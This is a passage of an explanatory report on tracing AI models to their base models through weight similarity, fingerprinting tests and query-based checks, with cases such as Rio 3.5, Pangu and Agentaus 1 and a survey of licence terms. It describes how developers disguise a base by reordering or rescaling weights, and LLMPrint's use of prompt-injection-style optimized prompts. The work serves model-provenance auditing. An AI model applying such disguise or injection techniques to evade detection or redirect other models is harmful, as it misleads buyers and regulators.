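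This calculation exposed Rio 3.5 Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters that IplanRio, the municipal IT company of Rio de Janeiro, released in June 2026. Its model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, described it as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B". IplanRio did not mention Nex-N2-Pro, which the Shanghai lab Nex-AGI had made by training the same Qwen model for long tasks such as coding.

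Nex-AGI made its accusation on the code-sharing site GitHub on 14 June. In that post, by the user 00INDEX, the lab called the published weights a direct merge of the two models. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) lists the measurements, with A as Nex-N2-Pro and B as Qwen:

| Part of the model | Estimated share of Nex (α) | Cosine similarity of the differences |
|---|---|---|
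| Routed experts | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear-attention projections | about 0.586 | 0.984 |

The figure of 0.993 thus describes the routed experts, the blocks from which some are selected for each token. They hold most of the weights in a model of this kind. The published ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 rounds the shares in the table. Nex-AGI found the same blend in all 60 layers and reported that other fine-tunes did not fit such a formula, according to *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026), which reproduces the opening of Nex-AGI's post.

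A cosine similarity of 0.993 leaves a remainder about 12 percent as long as the total difference between Rio 3.5 and Qwen. Rounding could explain much of this remainder, because developers store weights at limited precision and the differences between fine-tunes are small. A little extra training could also explain it. But the regularity of α is very hard to explain without a merge. It varied by only 0.0016 among the routed experts, and there is no reason to expect an independent training run to move every table in the direction Nex-AGI had moved it and stop at the same fraction of the distance.

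Nex-AGI had an obvious interest in the result, and AkitaOnRails did not repeat the calculation on the weights. Nex-AGI also reported that, without the hidden instruction to call itself Rio, the model gave its name as Nex in 95 of 120 answers. This kind of evidence can be gathered without access to the weights. IplanRio soon admitted the merge. The corrected version of prefeitura-rio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B* names both parent models, includes an apology, and attributes the release to an incorrect upload. IplanRio had meant to publish a version it had trained further by on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a student model on the student's own answers.

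IplanRio gave the same explanation to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo (Gonçalves, 2026, *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*). It said it had chosen merging because the method was efficient and used little of the city's computing power, and that someone had published test files in place of the final version. IplanRio thus conceded the merge and disputed only Nex-AGI's claim that it had done no training of its own.

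An analysis of the published file cannot show whether a better one existed on IplanRio's servers. AkitaOnRails finds the explanation possible but hard to accept, because the correction came about an hour after the accusation. If IplanRio publishes the distilled model, investigators can find the blend of Nex and Qwen that fits it best and subtract that blend from its weights. The remainder would roughly measure what IplanRio added.

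The missing name mattered because much of the model's ability probably came from Nex. In AkitaOnRails' test, a single programming task, Qwen scored 42 out of 100 and Nex-N2-Pro scored 83. The blogger did not run Rio 3.5, so it is unknown how much of that advantage survived the merge. Still, a buyer who read only the original card would have credited IplanRio with any improvement over Qwen.

### When someone has reordered or rescaled the weights

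All of these comparisons assume that weights in the same position in the two models correspond. A developer who wants to hide the base can break that correspondence without changing the model's output. For example, each layer has a feed-forward block, in which one table of weights produces several thousand intermediate values and the next table combines them. The developer can shuffle the intermediate values and rearrange both tables to match. The cosine similarity between either table and the original is then close to 0. The developer can also distort the comparison by multiplying some values in one table by a constant and dividing by it in the next.

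HuRef, a method from 2024, gets around this by comparing quantities that such changes don't affect. In the attention part of a layer, the query matrix Q and the key matrix K affect the result only through their product QKᵀ, if we ignore how the model encodes word order. Someone can disguise the matrices by replacing Q with QR and K with K(R⁻¹)ᵀ, where R is any invertible matrix, but the product stays the same because QRR⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ. HuRef builds its fingerprint from products of this kind.

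Other methods use a table's singular values, which measure how strongly the table stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Reordering the rows or columns doesn't change these values. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods for attention weights, SELF and GhostSpec. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) is a newer example. Its test set includes Qwen2.5-7B with its coding and mathematics versions, a copy with half the weights pruned, copies stored at 4-bit and 8-bit precision, and unrelated models such as Yi and GPT2-Large.

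To undo the disguise, AWM first searches for the rearrangement that best lines up one model's weights with the other's, then measures how similar they are. According to Tang and colleagues, all these methods can fail when later training changes the weights heavily, or when a developer alters the model's structure so much that few parts still correspond.

A similarity score also needs a standard for what counts as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) provides one by estimating how often two models that began from separate random weights would look this similar. The test relies on the order of a model's internal units being arbitrary at the start of training, so training could just as easily have produced a copy with those units shuffled.

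The investigator makes, say, 999 shuffled copies of model A and compares the original and each copy with model B. If the models are independent, the real A is no more likely than any copy to be the most similar to B, so its chance of coming first is one in 1,000. If it does come first, that is the p-value. The method also avoids the mistake made with Solar Open, because shuffled normalization weights still average about 1 and the copies would also score about 0.99.

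*Independence Tests for Language Models* applied such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair, including models with long fine-tuning. An investigator who requires a p-value below 0.001 should wrongly flag at most about one unrelated pair in 1,000, provided that the test's assumptions about the models' architecture and training hold. A second test matches the models' activations and is meant for models that have been deliberately disguised or have different architectures. It reliably separated related from unrelated models, but it doesn't give exact p-values. It can also find a single borrowed component, which would have been useful in a case like Naver's image encoder.

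### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE centered on a fingerprint that stays the same when a model's weights are reordered but discards nearly all the information in them. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. The group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each attention table and tracked how it changed from layer to layer. The two models' profiles had a correlation of 0.927, which HonestAGI considered too high for independent models.

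Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model. It said it had trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. Defenders of Pangu said the same calculation gave high correlations for other pairs of models with no known connection. But an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu alleged that colleagues had passed off other companies' models as their own. Outsiders could not confirm who the writer was.

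The correlation is weak evidence. It compares only a few dozen numbers for each kind of table in a model, with each number summarizing a table of millions of weights. If the spread of the weights tends to change similarly with depth in most language models, the profiles of unrelated models will correlate too. The choice of score can make this worse. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* notes that linear CKA, a popular measure of similarity, ignores the sign of a correlation when each model supplies only one number per position. Two profiles would then count as a match even if one rises where the other falls.

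Huawei's denial doesn't settle the matter either, since the use of Ascend chips shows where the training took place but not which weights it started from. The two models differ in structure, so Huawei would have had to copy and rearrange Qwen's weights to build its model from them, and a position-by-position comparison might miss that. The accusation remains unproven until someone produces better evidence, either from a test that first lines up the attention tables and has a known false-positive rate, or from early checkpoints of the kind Upstage showed.

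### Comparing internal activations

If the weights no longer correspond, an investigator can give both models the same texts and compare the internal values they produce. REEF, the best-known method of this kind, uses centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, CKA makes a table of how similar the internal values are for every pair of texts. It then centers the two tables and computes their cosine similarity. The models can have different widths because the size of each table depends only on the number of texts. The appendix to *AttnDiff* (2026), another method that relies on CKA, proves that the score stays the same when someone reorders, rotates or uniformly rescales a model's internal values.

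That flexibility can make unrelated data look similar. Tang and colleagues generated two independent sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 values. CKA gave them a similarity of 0.976, while a corrected formula gave 0.001. REEF also uses 200 texts, and its usual formula lacks the correction.

They then applied the corrected formula to seven pretrained models from families such as Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen, none of them derived from another. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, though REEF's rule treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, against 0.69 for the trained models, so shared architecture explains only part of the similarity. The rest probably comes from training on similar text for similar purposes.

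The scores of related and unrelated models can overlap. When Tang and colleagues ran REEF with the corrected formula, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version but 0.685 against the older Qwen2.5-7B.

These results seem to contradict Xu and Sheng (2026). *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* reports that both REEF and HuRef found the right base for all 48 derivatives in its comparison. But each method only had to pick the most similar of six base families, and the right answer was always among them. A regulator can seldom be sure of that. The true base may be missing from the list of candidates, or the developer may have trained the model from scratch. In either case the method must be able to reject every candidate, which the comparison didn't test.

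Xu and Sheng's own method compares how models respond to dangerous requests. They average a model's internal values over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and use the direction of the difference as a fingerprint. The fingerprint identified the right family for all 76 derivatives in their main test. Fingerprints from eight independently trained models scored below 0.1 against one another, so a cutoff of 0.2 produced no false matches in that small group.

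The fingerprint weakens when a derivative has lost much of its original behavior. Two models with broken safety training still scored about 0.5 against their bases. A pruned version of Llama scored only about 0.3 against other members of its family, slightly above the cutoff. Such a drop may also be a sign that someone has tampered with the model's refusals.

Models trained on the same data can also look as if one was derived from the other. In *TokenPrint*, Wu and colleagues gave 32 models 250 short texts to continue and compared the tokens each model ranked as most likely just before its final output. Pythia models of different sizes, which were trained on identical data but share no weights, overlapped by 0.48 on average. Three fine-tunes overlapped with their documented bases by only 0.39, and pairs with no known connection averaged 0.22.

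Tang and colleagues propose tracking how a model's internal values change from layer to layer instead of comparing them at one layer. Their method, TrFP, records how strongly each layer changes the values, how that change differs from the next layer's, and how far the values have moved from their starting point. Among 56 models from seven families, derivatives mostly stayed close to the path of their base, and different families followed separate paths. They report that the method still works after pruning, merging and deliberate attempts to evade it.

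### Which model came first

High similarity between two models doesn't show which developer copied the other, and both may have started from a third model. Release dates often settle the question, but not when one developer kept a model private for months before publishing it.

Li and colleagues found a way to tell from the weights which of two models is the parent and which is the child, using a third model of the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose a parent has two children whose fine-tuning changes are equally long and perpendicular. Measured from the parent, the directions to the two children have a cosine similarity of 0. Measured from one child, the directions to the parent and to the other child have a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, because the path to the other child leads partly back toward the parent. Of two models known to be parent and child, the one with the lower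 similarity is therefore probably the parent.

They tested this method on 176 models from 16 families. It put parent and child in the right order in 95.3 percent of cases. A version that compares only the main directions of change identified the original base in all 16 families. Telling a parent and child from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4 percent. The whole evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor, which any regulator could afford. However, the correct answers came from what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method works when developers try to hide a base.

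The method can reverse parent and child when a model is a merge. Rio 3.5 lies almost on a straight line between its two parents, Qwen and Nex-N2-Pro, so they are in nearly opposite directions from it and the score is close to −1. From Qwen, the other two models are in almost the same direction, and the score is about 0.99. With Nex-N2-Pro as the witness, the rule would therefore identify Rio 3.5 as the parent of Qwen. An investigator should check for a merge before trying to establish which model came first.

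## Finding the base through queries alone, and judging the proof

Many companies offer a model only as a service and keep its weights on their own servers. An outsider can send it text and study the replies, but can't compare its weights with another model's. The company may also alter the answers by adding a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's question), letting the model search the web, filtering its replies or sending different questions to different models. Most services choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

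System prompts, web search and sampling settings can change an answer without changing the model's weights, so an investigator should remove or control as many of them as the service allows. A programming interface usually gives more control than a chat page. Customers may be able to write their own system prompt, turn off web search and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, which are far more informative than the output token alone.

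### Asking the model its name

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is, but the answer is weak evidence. A model has no record of its own origin, so it generates a name as it does any other text, from its training and the system prompt. One line in that prompt can change the name, and a little fine-tuning can make the new name persist.

A model's answer about its own identity can also wrongly implicate another developer. The web contains many conversations with ChatGPT, and models trained on that text sometimes call themselves ChatGPT. DeepSeek V3 often did so when it came out in December 2024. DeepSeek can't have started from ChatGPT's weights, because OpenAI had never released them.

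Rio 3.5's habit of calling itself Nex was better evidence. Few web pages mention Nex, so a model is unlikely to have learned the name by accident. But a model trained on Nex's answers might also call itself Nex, so it took the comparison of weights to show a merge.

### Looking for shared mistakes

Teachers who suspect copying look for shared mistakes, because two pupils can easily reach the same right answer independently. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Stemma*. They use the questions from MMLU, a public exam with four answer choices per question, that best expose the habits of one candidate base.

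They start with 3,000 questions and put each to the base four times, rotating the options so that every answer appears once under each letter. They drop a question if the base's choice depends too much on the lettering, or if the base only narrowly prefers its answer to the next best, since a little fine-tuning could change that choice. Then they discard every question the base gets right, and favor wrong answers that an unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, doesn't share. The best 40 questions form the fingerprint. The suspect model answers them in all four arrangements, and its score is the share of those 160 answers that match the base's.

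Choosing the questions this way greatly widens the gap between a derived model and a separately trained one. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with its base on 32, and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B agreed with that base on 21. On 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version agreed on 39 and Qwen3-1.7B on 10, the number expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Falcon and OLMo families, which formed 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The related models included specialized fine-tunes, merges and models stored at lower precision. With the cutoff set so that 1 percent of the unrelated pairs matched by mistake, Stemma identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs.

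System prompts did little to hide a model. Zhang and colleagues ran seven instruction-tuned models in 11 altered configurations each, varying the system prompts, assigned roles, retrieved documents, step-by-step reasoning and sampling settings. Stemma recognized 93.5 percent of the related pairs at the same false positive rate. This is higher than in the main test, probably because this test left out the merges and specialized fine-tunes, which are harder to recognize.

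Building the fingerprint takes about four and a half minutes, and checking a model against it takes 38 seconds. But the investigator needs the base model's token probabilities to choose the questions, so an outsider usually can't use Stemma to test for descent from a closed model. The error rates also may not hold for models as large as those in actual disputes. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, while Rakuten's has 671 billion, and a larger model answers more of the exam questions correctly, which leaves fewer mistakes to choose from.

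### Prompts built for one model

An investigator can also construct prompts that make one particular base model behave oddly. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called LLMPrint. Prompt injection normally means inserting text into a model's input to override its usual behavior, and LLMPrint uses the same weakness to identify the model.

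They pick two tokens at random, say "river" and "seven". They begin the prompt with "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and add a string of further tokens, which a search program keeps altering until the base model prefers "river" to "seven" by a small margin. If z₁ and z₂ are the scores that the model gives the two tokens, the program tries to minimize

−log σ(z₁ − z₂) + α|z₁ − z₂|

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The left part shrinks as "river" pulls ahead. The right part grows with the gap, and α sets how heavily it counts. A further term keeps all other tokens less likely than "river". The investigator repeats this for many pairs and counts how many of the preferences the suspect model shares. If the interface returns no probabilities, the investigator sends each prompt many times and counts the answers instead.

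The narrow margin makes the fingerprint distinctive, because an unrelated model would favor the same option in a near tie only by chance. Hu and colleagues tested five base models with 463 further-trained versions and 230 versions stored at lower precision, and report high detection rates with almost no false positives. Most of the derivatives that went undetected had lost much of their general ability.

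Zhang and colleagues got a very different result when they ran LLMPrint on their own 770 pairs. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it detected 7.1 percent of the related pairs, and with altered system prompts and settings it detected none. Much of the trouble came from formatting, because they had often built the fingerprint on a model that received plain text and then queried a chat version, which wraps each message in special markers. But LLMPrint detected only 14.3 percent even when both models used the chat format.

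LLMPrint's reliance on near ties is probably both its strength and its weakness, since a small change in the input can reverse them. Stemma deliberately avoids them. Zhang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so their figures for LLMPrint may not be definitive either. They also found that a simpler method, which counts how often two models choose the same next token, ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma when every model received plain text, but did little better than chance with chat formatting. An error rate measured in a laboratory is therefore of little use unless the investigator can query the service in the same way.

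*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models' answers change after each query is altered, rather than the answers themselves. It subtracts each model's average change, then compares the changes that the same alteration caused in both models. On a public benchmark, it beat the other text-only methods that need no training of their own.

### Lists of likely next tokens

TokenPrint needs an interface that returns each model's most likely next tokens. For each of its 250 short texts, it takes the top 20 tokens from both models and divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. If ten of the 20 are the same, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Wu and colleagues found that the top five tokens work nearly as well as longer lists, which helps because services that return probabilities usually return them for only a few tokens. Changing the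 temperature has no effect because the tokens stay in the same order.

The method is better at finding the right family than the right model. Wu and colleagues took five of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 and ranked 33 candidates for each. The documented base was in the top two every time but ranked first only once. The instruction-tuned version of the same base ranked first twice. The other two top-ranked candidates were another R1 distillation, built on a larger Qwen model, and a small model from the next Qwen generation.

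Wu and colleagues then removed the true base from the list of candidates. TokenPrint always ranks some candidate first, and in all five cases it chose a model from the same developer. When they also removed the base's close relatives, the top candidate's lead over the second fell below 1 percent in four of the five cases. A near tie may therefore suggest that the true base isn't on the list, but they did not set a cutoff for rejecting every candidate.

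*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) points out that studies on recognizing a model from its text usually ask a program to choose from a fixed list of models, then report a single score. That score gives little idea of how well the program would tell closely related models apart, which it would have to do for a buyer who wants to know which version of Qwen is inside a product.

### Agentaus 1

Australia's Agentaus 1 shows how far an investigation can get through queries. Its developer, Trellis Data of Canberra, has contracts with the Department of Defence and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission. According to Telecompaper's *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia*, the company said the model was developed in Australia and ranked 43rd in the world, but didn't name the ranking. The Australian Government's AI company directory entry, *trellis data*,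 describes the Agentaus platform as a service for defence, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Doubts appeared as soon as the company launched the model in November 2026. 凤凰网 carried a report that AI commentators had run the model through a public fingerprinting website three times, and that the site matched it to DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 each time. The report concluded that this was no coincidence. But repeating a test only rules out a chance result from random sampling. If the site tends to mistake a certain kind of model for DeepSeek, it will do so all three times, and the report doesn't give the site's error rate.

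Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026) describes a more careful test of the model by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. ASPI turned off the model's reasoning mode, blocked web search and set the randomness to zero, then asked about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The model refused some questions and answered others incorrectly, and some of its answers matched DeepSeek's word for word or nearly so. When asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre, it first declined to answer and offered to discuss China's economic development instead. After further attempts, it described the crackdown accurately.

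ASPI did not get DeepSeek's exact wording from the official web application, where users can't turn off search or randomness. This is only weak evidence against its finding, because search results and random sampling would change the wording whatever the base model was. But anyone repeating the test needs an interface that lets them turn both off.

ASPI's Max Balafoutis considers the identical wording unlikely to be a coincidence. How unlikely it is depends on the sentence. If two unrelated models choose the same next token 80 percent of the time, the chance that they agree on all 40 tokens of an answer is 0.8⁴⁰, or about one in 7,500. But if both have learned a stock phrase from the same documents, they may agree on each token 99 percent of the time, which raises the chance to 0.99⁴⁰, or 67 percent. In one answer that ASPI published, Agentaus 1 denied that internment camps exist in Xinjiang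 and wrote of "vocational training centers", a Chinese government phrase that other Chinese models may also repeat. Putting the same questions to Qwen, GLM and Kimi at the same settings would be a useful control. Identical answers about a dull subject, such as how to clean a gutter, would be harder to explain by official language.

Trellis Data did not comment when Information Age asked whether DeepSeek was the foundation of Agentaus 1, but said that one of its models reuses DeepSeek's tokenizer, which "carries no weights, no knowledge, no opinions, and no intelligence". The model card it published in late November also states that Agentaus 1 uses this tokenizer. The company's description of a tokenizer is correct, and it means that the tokenizer can't be the source of DeepSeek's sentences about Xinjiang. The tokenizer might explain the match on the website, if the site's fingerprint depends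 partly on how a model splits text.

Balafoutis called the tokenizer strong but not quite conclusive evidence, because it is hard to take a tokenizer out of a foundation model without taking other information too. That difficulty seems overstated, since DeepSeek publishes its tokenizer as a separate file. A better argument is that pretraining a model of this size is expensive, and a company that had paid for it could show the records, as Upstage did within a day.

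No one has proved that Agentaus 1 contains any of DeepSeek's weights. The developer could have trained it on DeepSeek's answers, or on other text that contains them. It is also unclear which model national security clients are using. Trellis Data told Information Age that those clients' model "does not, and never has, used the DeepSeek tokeniser". That doesn't rule out another foreign base, or even DeepSeek, since a developer can replace a derivative's tokenizer. Outsiders can't test this model unless a client lets them. An auditor with access to the weights of both models could probably settle the matter in a few days.

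### Why distillation can resemble descent

Query tests compare the tokens that models output, so a well-distilled student will match its teacher on many tests without sharing any weights. The match ought to be closest on the kind of question the developer used for distillation. A fine-tuned copy also keeps the base's quirks on subjects the developer didn't train on. An investigator who suspects distillation should therefore ask about obscure subjects.

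TokenPrint traced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to Qwen, its base model. SCOUT, the method presented in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), traces the same model to R1, its teacher. Both results are correct, so a report that a model "matches DeepSeek" is ambiguous unless the investigator specifies whether the test detects the base or the teacher.

SCOUT tested two of the R1 distillations, their two Qwen bases and 12 models that other developers had made from the distillations. On all four sets of prompts, it traced the distillations and the 12 later models to R1, but did not trace either base to it. Ten of the 12 had been trained further without any more of R1's answers, so R1's influence can persist through at least some later training.

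Identifying the teacher a model was distilled from can require knowing the base model first. An older detector, DistillDetect, did as well as SCOUT on mathematics when it could compare each model with its Qwen base from before distillation. When it could compare them only with the already distilled model, it traced just three of the 12 later models to R1 on each of two prompt sets, because it was measuring the later training instead of the distillation.

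Shared training data made the Pythia models look related, and it can do the same for models from different developers. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia with RWKV-4-Pile, which has an entirely different architecture but was trained on the same public text collection. After correcting for common words, they found an overlap of 0.43, the same as among the Pythia models themselves. Pairs with no known connection averaged 0.15. Synthetic text from popular models now circulates in public datasets, so two companies may train on the same DeepSeek answers without either having dealt with DeepSeek.

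### Nemotron and Qwen

Nvidia's Nemotron models are a good test of how well similarity indicates descent, because Nvidia discloses their bases. Some start from Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights, and some from weights that Nvidia trained itself. For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues found the most similar models in a catalog and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco compared weights and looked at the nearest 15 models in a catalog of 184, while VAIL compared behavior and looked at the nearest 100 in a catalog of 1,159. VAIL's method uses the model's scores for every possible next token, which few services return.

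| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbors by weights (Cisco) | Range | Qwen share of neighbors by behavior (VAIL) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 7–33% | 28.1% (27 models) | 0–54% |
| Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% (9 models) | 7–33% | 20.4% (10 models) | 1–38% |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 0% | 3.9% (9 models) | 0–18% |
| Share expected from the catalog alone | 12.0% | | 14.9% | |

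On average, both methods put the three groups in the order that Nvidia's documentation implies. Randomly reshuffling the models among the groups would produce an order this clear only about once or twice in 100,000 tries. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen weights, had no more Qwen neighbors than expected from the catalogs.

The ranges give more reason for caution when judging a single model. One Nemotron model with a documented Qwen base had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbors by behavior, while another, with Nvidia's own weights, had 38. An investigator who relied on this count would have wrongly concluded that the second model was derived from Qwen and the first was not.

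The models with Nvidia's own weights had the expected number of Qwen neighbors when compared by weights, but more than expected when compared by behavior. Training on text written by Qwen models would produce this pattern, and Nvidia documents using such text. Chang and colleagues consider this explanation possible but can't rule out that differences between the two catalogs are responsible.

Under Cisco's Constitution, similarity alone doesn't prove that one model descends from another, even when the similarity is in the weights. The claim needs official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative third-party analysis. This rule is plainly right for query tests. It is less strict than it may look for weight comparisons, because a careful one by a competent outsider could count as third-party analysis. That leaves room for a case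 like Rio 3.5, where the weights followed the formula for a merge almost exactly.

### What a false positive rate means for one accusation

A false positive rate of 1 percent sounds reassuring, but it applies to a single comparison. Suppose that an investigator compares a model trained from scratch with each of 184 candidate bases, the number in Cisco's catalog. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

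1 − 0.99¹⁸⁴ ≈ 0.84

or 84 percent. The investigator should expect nearly two false matches.

If the model is a derivative and its base is in the catalog, a test as sensitive as Stemma would find the base 88 percent of the time. It would also produce about 1.8 false matches among the other 183 candidates, so only about one match in three would be the true base.

Real comparisons are not independent, because many of the candidates are related. If an unrelated model happens to resemble one version of Qwen, it will probably resemble several. The chance of a false match is therefore somewhat lower than 84 percent, but false matches will tend to occur in groups. Five matches with the same family may look like five separate confirmations even though they have the same cause.

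To keep the risk of any false match at about 1 percent across 184 candidates, each comparison needs a false positive rate of about one in 18,400. No query test has demonstrated a rate close to this. Stemma's 672 unrelated pairs are too few, since even with no false positives among them, the true rate could still be about one in 220. Weight tests need the same correction. A shuffling test with 999 copies can't give a p-value below one in 1,000, and at that threshold there is still a 17 percent chance of a false match somewhere in the catalog. The investigator can easily fix this by making more copies.

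Query tests work better with fewer candidates. A configuration file, a tokenizer or a remark in a model card may point to one base before fingerprinting begins. The investigator then makes only one comparison, and the 1 percent figure applies without adjustment. Someone who has already searched a whole catalog can retest the leading candidate with new questions, which removes the effect of luck but not of shared training data.

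A test's false positive rate also depends on which unrelated models it is tried on. A DeepSeek derivative is easy to tell from an old Falcon model. For Agentaus 1, the right comparison group would be models that learned from DeepSeek's answers but don't derive from its weights. If a test hasn't been tried on such models, its false positive rate for this case is unknown.

### How much proof a decision needs

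A buyer can act on a single match, because asking a supplier to name the base does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Before publishing, a journalist should try the same questions on other models and be able to state the test's error rate and how many candidates it covered. To impose a penalty, a regulator needs the weights, the training records or an admission. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn against using Stemma's scores as the sole basis for enforcement. By this standard, ASPI's findings justify the Australian government asking for Trellis Data's training records, but not declaring that the model is DeepSeek's.

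The absence of a match is weak evidence too. Stemma missed one related pair in eight among models whose developers had not tried to hide anything, and developers who do want to hide a base can weaken or remove its fingerprint. If a supplier offers a result showing no match from a public fingerprinting site, the buyer should still ask for the name of the base in writing.

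## Checking what the base model's licence requires

Licences differ within the Qwen family, so a developer's obligations to Alibaba depend on which Qwen model it built on. Alibaba released the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The 3-billion version has Alibaba's own Qwen Research License, which doesn't allow commercial use, according to the licence list in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study that used all four versions.

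Terms also change between releases. According to ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, MiniMax's licence for its M2.7 model required written permission for any commercial use. For M3, only larger businesses need permission. An investigator therefore has to find the licence file that came with the exact version the developer used.

### MIT and Apache 2.0

The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as the copyright notice and licence text appear in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". It doesn't require a derivative to credit the base model in its name or interface, and it has no forbidden uses or size threshold.

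Apache 2.0, which covers most Qwen models, requires slightly more. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. If the base model came with a NOTICE file, they must also include its attributions. A table in *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) shows that Apache 2.0 explicitly grants users patent rights, which the MIT licence does not.

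Both licences let a developer put its own terms on a derivative, so a new licence is not in itself a violation. MiniMax put its own licence on Music 3, which it fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, and kept the Apache reference for Qwen in the licence file. *MiniMax commercial licensing*, a help page from Comfy, which sells MiniMax licences, warns customers not to confuse the two licences. Rakuten was free to choose Apache 2.0 for its own work, but not to remove DeepSeek's notice.

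Keeping the notice doesn't necessarily reveal the base model. A copyright line usually gives a company and a year, so someone who finds DeepSeek's name in a file may still not know which DeepSeek model the developer used, or whether the developer took only some of DeepSeek's code.

### Llama, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax

Meta's terms for Llama 4 require much more visible credit. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), anyone who distributes a derivative must supply the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so it applies to distillation, which MIT and Apache 2.0 don't mention. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* specifies the attribution line for a Notice file and makes Meta's use policy part of the contract.

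A company also needs a separate licence from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4 came out. Very few companies are that large, so 虎嗅网 overstates the restriction when it concludes that large companies cannot use Llama. Only that month counts, so a company that grows past 700 million later doesn't need permission for Llama 4. European developers face a bigger obstacle, because Meta doesn't license its multimodal Llama 4 models to companies based in the EU. Europeans may still use products that others have built with them.

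Alibaba has two licences of its own for Qwen2.5. The Research License covers the 3-billion-parameter version and prohibits commercial use. The licence for the 72-billion-parameter version allows commercial use but requires Alibaba's permission for products with more than 100 million monthly users. Both require developers who publish a derivative to keep Alibaba's notice and put "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation.

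Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a *Modified MIT License*, which adds one sentence to the MIT licence. That sentence requires a commercial product or service to display "Kimi K2" prominently in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

The licence for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, is stricter and is no longer described as MIT (Willison, 2026). It keeps the display rule, with the new model's name, and adds a rule for companies that run a "Model as a Service" business. Such a company needs a separate agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months. The revenue need not come from K3, or even from AI. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that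 resells models already exceeds it.

Moonshot AI defines "Model as a Service" as letting outsiders use a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data, for example through an API. The definition excludes products that use the model only within specific features, and companies that only relay requests to models hosted by others. Neither the display rule nor the agreement rule applies to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners".

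MiniMax's licence for M3 also borrows the MIT wording but limits the free grant to non-commercial use. Commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. They also need MiniMax's written authorization if their products that use M3 earn more than $20 million a year. Below that, an email to MiniMax is enough. These rules expressly cover hosted services and fine-tuned versions.

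An appendix to MiniMax's M3 licence forbids military use of the model and its derivatives. The Saudi company HUMAIN planned to publish humain-m3 under this licence, which would extend the ban to anyone who downloads humain-m3. The licence does not exclude South Korea, although some other MiniMax licences do.

### Copies and services

The MIT and Apache conditions apply to copies of the software. A company that publishes a model's weights, or ships them inside a phone app, gives each recipient a copy and has to include the notice. If a company instead keeps the weights on its own servers, the notice must stay with those copies and with any copy it gives to a hosting provider, but customers never see it because they receive only the model's answers. The Llama, Kimi and MiniMax licences also cover hosted models, because they attach conditions to products and services that use the model.

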